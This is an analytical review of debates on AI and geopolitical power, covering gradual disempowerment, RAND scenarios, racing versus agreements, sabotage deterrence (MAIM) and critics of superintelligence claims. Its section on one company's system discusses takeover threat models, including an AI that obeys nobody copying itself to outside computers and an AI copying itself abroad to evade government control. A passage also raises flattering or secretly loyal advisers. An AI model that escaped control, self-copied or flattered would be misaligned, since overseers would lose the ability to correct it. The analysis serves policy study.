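In all these outcomes, somebody ends up in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone seizing it or any AI trying to take over.

They begin by asking why governments and economies serve people as well as they do now. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. A less obvious reason is that institutions need people. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumers, who get most of their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to provide schools and avoid angering too many people.

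If AI did nearly all the work, these reasons would weaken. Competition would push institutions to hand work over to AI even if their leaders disliked the result. A company that waited for human managers to approve each decision would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept people in charge of its defence and economic planning could fall behind its rivals. A country could therefore lead the world in AI while its citizens lost most of their influence over how it was run.

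Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps because the government shares out the profits from AI, but they make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not be enough to prevent either, because the owners would face the same competitive pressure.

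The closest existing examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes from their citizens. Their governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway stayed democratic after it found large amounts of oil in 1969, perhaps because it was already a democracy and its people went on working and paying taxes. There is no example yet of a democracy that doesn't need its people to work.

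Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account considers only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks it leaves out conflict and organised resistance, although people have often changed how their societies used a technology. He also expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which could turn a slow decline into something quite different.

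Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics, and that governments could use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Both sides could be right about different periods. A strike is a serious threat while an economy needs its workers but not once machines can replace them, so resistance would have its best chance early on.

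### One developer or many

In another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues examine how the outcome depends on the number of developers. They interviewed 26 experts and wrote eight scenarios, which they chose for their impact rather than their probability.

| Result | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
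|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | A coalition of democracies leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

Every result appears in both columns, so the number of developers does not determine who wins. The right-hand column fits the slogan about getting there first, and its scenarios differ largely because of their assumptions about control. In "The New '90s", American companies work closely with their government, AGI does what its makers intend, and rivals are more than a year behind. In "The AGI Coup", companies and armed forces rely on AGI for more and more critical tasks because the cautious ones fall behind, and both the United States and its adversaries lose power.

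"Authoritarian Advantage" depends on obedience in a different way. Dictators often get bad information because their subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth. Pavel and colleagues suggest that an AGI could solve this problem because it would be loyal and "presumably truthful". That is a strong assumption. A company that wanted to please a dictator might train its AI to flatter, and an AI secretly loyal to someone else would be a worse adviser than a frightened subordinate.

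The scenarios also show why a government might take control of AI from companies. In "The New '90s", AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them, so Washington decides that wide access is too dangerous and directs development itself. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, defences keep up with attacks, and the government lets companies and universities use AGI widely.

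Having many developers would make a coup by one of them harder, but would not necessarily make people safer. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap and easy to copy, and governments, criminals and political extremists all have it. States use up their resources dealing with one emergency after another, and nobody is dominant or able to keep order.

### One company, one system

Suppose a company in California trains the first superintelligent system, using data centres in Texas that it rents from a cloud company. The things that bring control are in several different hands:

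| What brings control | Who has it | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The company, and in practice the few employees who can copy or change them | Retrain the system, copy it, or decide what it will refuse |
| The chips | The cloud company | Limit how many copies run, or shut them all down |
| Legal authority | Congress, the president and the courts | Forbid, command or seize, as long as others comply |
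| The guns | The armed forces and the police | Enter the company's offices and the data centres |

Which of these decides the outcome depends on who obeys:

| Assumption | What decides | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| The AI obeys nobody and can copy itself to computers elsewhere | The weights | The AI |
| The AI obeys nobody but runs only in the Texas data centres | The chips | The people who can shut it down, if they notice in time |
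| The AI obeys the company, the company obeys the law, and the government answers to voters | Legal authority | The United States and its people |
| The AI obeys a chief executive who defies the government | The guns at first, the weights later | The government if it acts early, the chief executive if it does not |
| The AI obeys a president who ignores Congress and the courts | The guns, once AI can operate them without soldiers | The president and a small circle |
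| Other companies have similar systems within weeks | The chips, because they determine how many copies each company can run | No single company |

Only the third row, where everyone does as they should, leads naturally to "The United States wins." In the last row, the country might also end up ahead of its rivals because it has most of the world's AI chips, but the power would be spread among several companies.

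A chief executive's ability to defy the government would depend heavily on timing. On the day training ends, the company still depends on rented chips, the local power supply and employees who can call the police, and soldiers could occupy the data centres within hours. If the chief executive has a few months, the AI might copy itself to other countries, find ways to disable military communications, or design weapons that need no soldiers. The government would then have the same legal authority but fewer ways to enforce it.

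The government might not know it needed to act. AI companies test and use their models internally before they release them, and a chief executive who planned to seize power would have a strong reason to extend that period. The independent evaluators Amodei proposes could warn the government, but only if a law or an agreement had put them in place before training finished.

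## If a decisive advantage is possible, is that a reason to race?

If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, an advantage that large would affect how its rivals behave, how much harm a mistake could do, and who ends up in charge of the winning country. Whether to race depends on these effects as well as on the danger of letting a rival build it first, which many people think is enough to settle the question.

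### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race need. One is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival. The paper does not defend either assumption, but argues that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

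War could come before anyone finishes. A government that expects an American superintelligence to end its independence has a reason to attack the project while it still can. It might gamble that Washington would not start a nuclear war over a limited attack on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this, and doubt all of them:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
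- It might hide its progress, but a project that size would be hard to conceal.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be too close to leave the United States any spare time for safety.

Better security would not solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the technology and has more reason to attack if they cannot.

The United States would also have to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is to lose control, but a system that could defeat any army would be just as dangerous to its makers if they did. They also think the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. That speed would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

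Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy American democracy, because the few people in charge of it could use it to seize power at home.

### Which premise would a supporter of racing deny?

The argument works well as a warning, because a superintelligence powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke an attack and to be disastrous in the wrong hands. But this does not show that racing is a mistake, since the alternative could be worse.

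Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a decisive advantage is a reason to race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cared only about national survival would go ahead. But they argue that an agreement could reduce the 20 per cent risk. If that risk fell below 10 per cent, the same government would stop.

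Supporters of a race could reject several other steps. Andreessen denies that AI could have goals of its own, so he would dismiss the danger of losing control. Aschenbrenner takes that danger seriously but thinks a big lead would give the United States time to deal with it.

Others may doubt that China would attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues partly agree, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine starting a war over seemingly harmless research. But Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion. A race would also increase the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, turns into war.

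The step most open to challenge is probably the claim that countries could check whether others were keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman rely on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not so widespread that inspections expose other secrets. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general fails both tests, but that a superintelligence project would pass because it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product.

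Vaynman and Volpe sound less hopeful. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to carry recognisable marks or run on distinct hardware. By late 2026 it was also harder to tell a superintelligence project from ordinary business, because American companies were selling their best models to the public and using them to build the next ones.

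### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Supporters of a race often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, where each side would rather hold back together than win alone, and races only if it expects the other to race.

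In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the values in the prisoner's dilemma. They think a race would be worse for both sides than its supporters assume, so they lower the value of that outcome from 2 to 1. They also doubt that one side would gain a decisive advantage by racing while the other doesn't, so they lower the value of that outcome from 4 to 3.

| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Supporters of a race, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised values |
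|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Katzke and Futerman's values, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance, p, that its rival will do the same, because holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Inspections that are far from perfect could then be good enough. But this follows from the assumption that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which few supporters of a race would accept.

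Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant choice after their revisions. But on their numbers, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a government should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers.

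Their reasons for thinking a race so dangerous are more convincing than their table. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Learning that a model is dangerous is of little use if competition prevents anyone from stopping. And many of the remedies are laws, treaties and public debates, which take time no matter how good the technology is.

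They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race either way. They think that case is unrealistic, because a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

### How sure of control would a country have to be?

A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on control. The values are only for illustration. Suppose winning the race is worth 100, losing it is worth 0, and agreed slower development is worth 30. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, the result is worth −100 to everyone. The country has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and c is the probability that the winner, whichever country it is, keeps control. Racing is then worth

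c × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0) − 100 × (1 − c) = 160c − 100

Racing is better than the agreement only if c is above 130 ÷ 160, or about 81 per cent. Racing is worth 44 if c is 90 per cent, but only 12 if c is 70 per cent. Someone who valued the agreement at 50 would need to be about 94 per cent sure of control to prefer racing.

People also disagree about how bad a rival's victory would be, and the effect of that disagreement depends on what the country would do instead of racing. The last column of the table assumes that no agreement is possible. If the country stands aside, its rival is certain to win. Because the rival has no need to hurry, it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping control.

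| Value of a rival's victory | Chance of control needed for racing to beat an agreement that holds | Chance of control needed for racing to beat standing aside |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 75% |
| 0 | 81% | 56% |
| −50 | 93% | 32% |
| −100 | Racing is never better | Racing is always better |

If an agreement would hold, fear of a Chinese victory is a reason to sign it rather than race, because a race brings a 40 per cent chance that China wins. That fear favours racing only if the alternative is to let China win.

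Real agreements might fail. Suppose a rival's victory is worth −50 and racing, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of control, is worth 12. An agreement is worth 30 if it holds. If the rival secretly breaks it and wins, the result is worth −55 on average, including the rival's 10 per cent chance of losing control. The agreement is then better than racing only if it has at least a 79 per cent chance of holding, a much more demanding threshold than one in nine. Amodei's call for slower progress depends less on China keeping its word, but he would slow down only by the length of the American lead.

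### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Another way to stop a rival is to threaten its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Like Katzke and Futerman, they accept that a state close to superintelligence would alarm its rivals, but they hope this will keep the peace, because no state will make a bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to sabotage it. Sabotage would begin in secret and escalate to open attacks only if the target did not back down.

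In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The main problem is the threshold for an attack. Hendrycks has suggested acting when thousands of AIs are doing fully automated AI research, but Abecassis replies that this would leave almost no time to react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a country could keep advancing without giving its rival a clear reason to attack.

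Rivals would also struggle to see how close a project was. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

He also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. In exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept going. A state that hoped to dominate the world would probably accept a delay, so its rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which could lead to war. Abecassis would set the threshold much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computers, which outsiders can see. This would also delay some of AI's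 benefits.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better protection against hackers could leave missiles as the only credible threat. Improvements in algorithms and hardware would also eventually make the biggest data centres unnecessary, so deterrence could only work temporarily. They cannot say whether deterrence would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that MAIM will happen at all, using three steps:

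1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. It responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

The product is about 25 per cent. Delaney partly answers Abecassis on thresholds by arguing that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before NATO shot them down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that NATO never would.

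MAIM would also call for strange policies. Delaney notes that its supporters should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want perfect security, because rivals need to see what is going on. Few governments would deliberately leave their most valuable technology open to sabotage.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the plan in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They respond to an objection they attribute to Abecassis, Delaney and Peter Wildeford, that governments may lack the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree because they expect security officials to understand the stakes. They also argue that if a state let AI design its own successors, even its allies would be alarmed, because they too would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI.

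Researchers at RAND, including two who reviewed the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), have since proposed calmer alternatives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, which would give a rival less reason to attack it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience works against MAIM, though, because a project that can survive sabotage is hard to deter by threatening sabotage.

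### Promising not to use the advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could get far ahead without frightening its rivals into war. It defines restraint as a decision not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI made that easy. The United States could keep building powerful AI, but it would have to convince its rivals that it would keep to this decision.

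That is difficult for two reasons. A country that dominated the world would have little to fear from breaking its word, because the states it had deceived could no longer punish it. Its intentions could also change. A president who sincerely made the promise might be out of office by the time the country gained its advantage, or might find the power too tempting.

Patell and Guest's options include public commitments and rules for an AI's behaviour that require it to respect other countries' sovereignty. Such a rule would reassure China only if the US could not secretly change it. Patell and Guest therefore also look for guarantees that would make an attack on another country's survival difficult or impossible. Some of these guarantees depend on technology that does not exist yet.

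They think partial reassurance might be enough, because a rival would already be unsure about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. The combined risk is 10 per cent. If American promises halved the last figure, the risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war.

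Sharing safety research is another way to reassure a rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods could be harder to share, because a method that makes a model more obedient may also make it more useful to an army.

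### Would going faster be safer?

In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that moving faster could make the world more stable. She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, while governments are guessing at one another's abilities and intentions. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge a crisis. Once AGI existed, it could help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

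Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the Cuban missile crisis came a year after American intelligence discovered how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. That knowledge did not prevent the most dangerous crisis of the period, though better information about intentions might have helped.

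Her argument also assumes that governments can see enough of one another's progress, for example through published tests and the size of data centres. A race gives governments reasons to hide that progress, and she acknowledges that an open country could lose out to a secretive one. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns that competition already leads companies to cut corners. He notes that outside testers often get only days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months.

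Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is a few years away, as many researchers now believe, the uncertain period is already short, so going faster would do less to shorten it. Her case for openness does not depend on the date and would apply equally to a slowdown.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

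Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

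The incident channel could help prevent the misunderstandings Kreps fears. If a training run failed mysteriously, or AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other, officials could ask what had happened before they assumed the worst. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would reduce a different danger but would not slow a race, since a country could keep that promise while building superintelligence as fast as possible. Neither government announced a limit on AI development or a system of inspections, which Katzke and Futerman think the two countries need in order to trust each other to hold back.

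## Do safety advocates and accelerationists share one picture of intelligence?

Some critics of the AI industry think that safety advocates and accelerationists make the same mistake. Doctorow (2023), in *The real AI fight*, wrote that effective accelerationists and effective altruists are in "vigorous agreement about something genuinely stupid". Many safety advocates belong to effective altruism, a charitable movement. If these critics are right, the idea that intelligence brings decisive power may have spread through one small culture without much evidence.

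### What the critics say about intelligence

Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres made this charge in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. People in these movements mostly expect advanced technology to transform humanity, and Gebru and Torres think this expectation drives the effort to build AGI. They describe the goal as "a superior being akin to a machine-god", according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper. They call the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

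In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that people who hope for AGI and people who fear it imagine the same "all-knowing, all-powerful entity," either solving every problem or turning on its makers. Both groups assume that enough intelligence brings unlimited power.

Jaiswal objects that intelligence alone would not end war and hunger, because ending them takes cooperation. This objection is stronger against the accelerationists' promises than against the safety advocates' warnings. A government can refuse to distribute food no matter how good an AI's plan is, but an AI might need much less help from people to do harm.

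In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres challenges the warnings. Torres once found them fairly convincing, but came to think that nobody had a plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. Some people answer that a superintelligence would have technology that looks like magic to us. Torres replies that anything might then happen, including nothing bad. The same reply works against Andreessen's hope that AI will cure all diseases and take people to the stars.

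Torres also considers the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because so much is at stake. By that reasoning, you should never sneeze again if someone warns you that your next sneeze will blow up the universe. But many leading safety advocates do not think the chance is tiny. Amadori and colleagues list estimates of 50 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, and 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei, whose figure includes deliberate misuse.

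In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their probability of doom. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent, and Bender and Hanna dismiss them as "based in fantasy rather than data". Such a wide range suggests that people are guessing, but it doesn't show that the low guesses are right.

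In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna argued that AI's "boosters" and "doomers" are flip sides of the same coin. Some of the harms their book describes came from AI that worked badly. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of a theft. The system was not very intelligent, but it affected his life because the police trusted it. This fits Patel's view that power comes largely from authority. It is also a small example of institutions handing decisions to AI, which Christiano feared in 2019.

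*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, says the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 make it hard to dismiss AI's reasoning as hype. But a system can reason brilliantly and have little power, so Bender and Hanna could be wrong about AI's abilities and still be right to doubt that it will take over the world.

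The science journalist Adam Becker, who wrote *More Everything Forever* (2025), thinks fears of superintelligence rest partly on the misconception that intelligence is a "monolithic, measurable trait", according to the podcast Keen On America. This criticism is a problem for Andreessen, who relies on research that gives each person a single score. It applies less to Bostrom's account of power, because he divides intelligence into six abilities and asks what each could do.

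His account of speed is more exposed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates it as a rule that can be written

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving it, and R is how strongly it resists improvement. If a system works on itself, O rises with I, so intelligence grows faster and faster as long as R stays low. The rule treats intelligence as a single quantity. If an AI became a thousand times better at mathematics but hardly any better at understanding people, we could not use the rule to work out how much more powerful it had become. *Don't Fear the Reaper* disputes that self-improvement would be so fast, but leaves aside Bostrom's claim that sufficient intelligence brings a decisive advantage.

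### The five steps compared

These critics treat "intelligence brings power" as one belief. Dividing it into the five steps shows more clearly who holds which parts of it.

| Step | Bostrom, 2014 | Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Christiano, 2014 and 2019 | Andreessen, 2023 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence gives power | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted, for many AI systems together | Asserted, for people who use AI | Asserted | Not addressed |
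| 2. The lead lasts | Asserted, if takeoff is fast | Not addressed | Denied, unless progress is abrupt | Not addressed | Asserted | Not addressed |
| 3. Conversion | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted, with people's consent | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| 4. Overcoming resistance | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted, once people depend on AI | Not addressed | Asserted, even against nuclear weapons | Not addressed |
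| 5. Someone identifiable controls the result | Asserted: one AI | Asserted: AI, never its makers | Denied | Asserted: its owners | Asserted: the United States, if it can control the AI | Asserted: the United States |

A writer may still accept a claim marked "Not addressed." Yudkowsky and Soares say little about how long a lead lasts because they think it makes no difference who is ahead. Andreessen might well agree with Aschenbrenner about nuclear weapons if asked.

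The third step is the only one all six accept, and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Aschenbrenner is thinking of billions of tiny drones, while the White House mostly means exports, standards and faster adoption by the armed forces. Five of the six assert the first step. The White House does not, because its argument depends on the size of a country's AI industry, not on how intelligent its models are.

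The closest match between the camps is between Bostrom, a safety writer, and Aschenbrenner, a supporter of the AI race who used to work on safety. Both assert all five steps, and they differ mainly over who ends up in control. Andreessen and the White House have much more influence on policy, but they never argue for the steps that turn a large advantage into domination.

Amadori and colleagues sort people by what they predict and reach a similar result. The dominance and extinction doctrines share the premise that intelligence brings decisive power, but differ over whether people could control an AI that had it. They place Andreessen, along with the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, under "replacement", the doctrine that rejects the premise.

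Andreessen doesn't fit there perfectly, since he fears that AI will bring China global dominance. Amodei is even harder to place, because Amadori and colleagues quote him in support of all three doctrines. They acknowledge that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous. Two members of the group work for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, so they have some reason to emphasise how many experts expect it to be powerful.

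### Where the camps part

In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls the argument between accelerationists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two camps about an inch apart and the field of AI ethics about three feet away. Torres is mainly comparing their hopes for the distant future. The camps disagree much more about who would hold power, and accelerationists also disagree about this among themselves.

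Andreessen thinks AI will remain a tool. Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism who writes as "Beff Jezos", thinks future life may be entirely technological and says his movement has no particular allegiance to biology. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or nearly zero. Part of his confidence may come from what he counts as a catastrophe, which might not include machines peacefully replacing human beings. That outcome would contradict Andreessen's prediction.

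The camps do not divide neatly over speed either. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner take a sudden jump in capability seriously, while Christiano warned in 2019 about a gradual loss of control. Verdon describes companies, and even capitalism as a whole, as existing kinds of superhuman intelligence. On that view, superintelligence would continue something people have experienced for centuries.

Many accelerationists also want developers to publish advanced AI openly, so that a thousand good AGIs can stop a dangerous one. Truthdig compares this to the gun lobby's argument that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. The plan works only if no AI gets far ahead before the others can respond. Accelerationists who support it are therefore rejecting the strong form of the premise, that the first superintelligence would overpower everyone, even if their slogans suggest otherwise.

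Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on so little. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen considers building AI a moral obligation. This is a fair objection to treating them as one movement, but a weaker one to the claim that they share a premise, since two people can agree that intelligence brings decisive power and still disagree about whether to build AI.

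### Who promotes the idea of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies the rhetoric of the AI race more than the beliefs behind it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he says that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. He does see a race to AGI, but mostly between American companies. He adds that many people who promote the idea of a race with China could gain from it through investment, looser regulation or political influence. In April 2026 he and three colleagues returned to the subject in *When the Chips Are Down*, whose subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the race.

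*On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, a Literary Hub extract from Bender and Hanna's book, describes men who made huge claims with little evidence as they sought money from an American defence establishment trying to beat the Soviet Union. Bender and Hanna see the same habits in AI's boosters today.

Frightening predictions can help a company too. Religion News Service observes that boosters take stories about an AI apocalypse as evidence that the technology is powerful and worth investing in. Anthropic once told potential investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This sales pitch relied on the second step, and it looks doubtful given how quickly rivals caught up with Anthropic in 2026.

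But a wish to sell AI cannot explain every warning. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that would end the main business of the companies their warnings are said to promote. People who were not selling AI also feared China. The Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior officials came back to China, though those officials may have learned some of their ideas from people who were selling AI.

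Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts part of the premise. He thinks it plausible that AI could one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he objects that people describe a race between countries when there is little evidence that China has joined one. This objection leaves open whether winning such a race would bring dominance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also explains how people with different beliefs can support the same policies, such as chip controls and new power stations. Some want their country to win because they expect superintelligence. Others regard superintelligence as a fantasy but want to stay ahead in an important ordinary technology. He thinks this difference in beliefs is dangerous, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of what the bombs could do.

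### Does the premise's origin matter?

The people who made AI a race read some of the same authors as safety advocates. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel all endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) notes that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invested early in the AI company DeepMind.

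Many well-informed people believe the premise, but their agreement is weaker evidence for it if they took the idea from the same source rather than reaching it independently. Surveys of experts may have the same flaw. Bostrom used them to estimate when human-level AI might arrive, but *Making AI Inevitable* suggests that many of the researchers who answered had already absorbed the ideas of earlier prophets of superintelligence.

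Still, an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler searched for order in the planets' orbits partly because he believed God had designed the heavens geometrically, but astronomers accept his laws because they fit the observations. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, some twenty years before the organised Extropian movement began. Analysts at RAND and CNAS, whose background is in defence policy, take the possibility of a large AI advantage seriously, though many doubt it would be decisive. People may share the premise because parts of it are true.

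The critics must also answer more than one safety argument. Barnett and colleagues, who write from the accelerationist side, complain that "no single text" unifies the safety advocates. Carlsmith's argument does not require superintelligence, and Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing power without any AI trying to take it. Showing that a machine-god is impossible would refute Yudkowsky and Soares, but not Carlsmith or Kulveit and colleagues.

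Some opponents of strict AI regulation do not believe in the machine-god either. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are "not capable of reaching AGI", and he put the risk of extinction at zero. Ng said AGI was many decades away, though the mathematical results of 2026 have since made such long forecasts harder to defend. Both opposed tight restrictions because they thought AI was too limited to be so dangerous, which is close to the opposite of the belief that Gebru and Torres describe.
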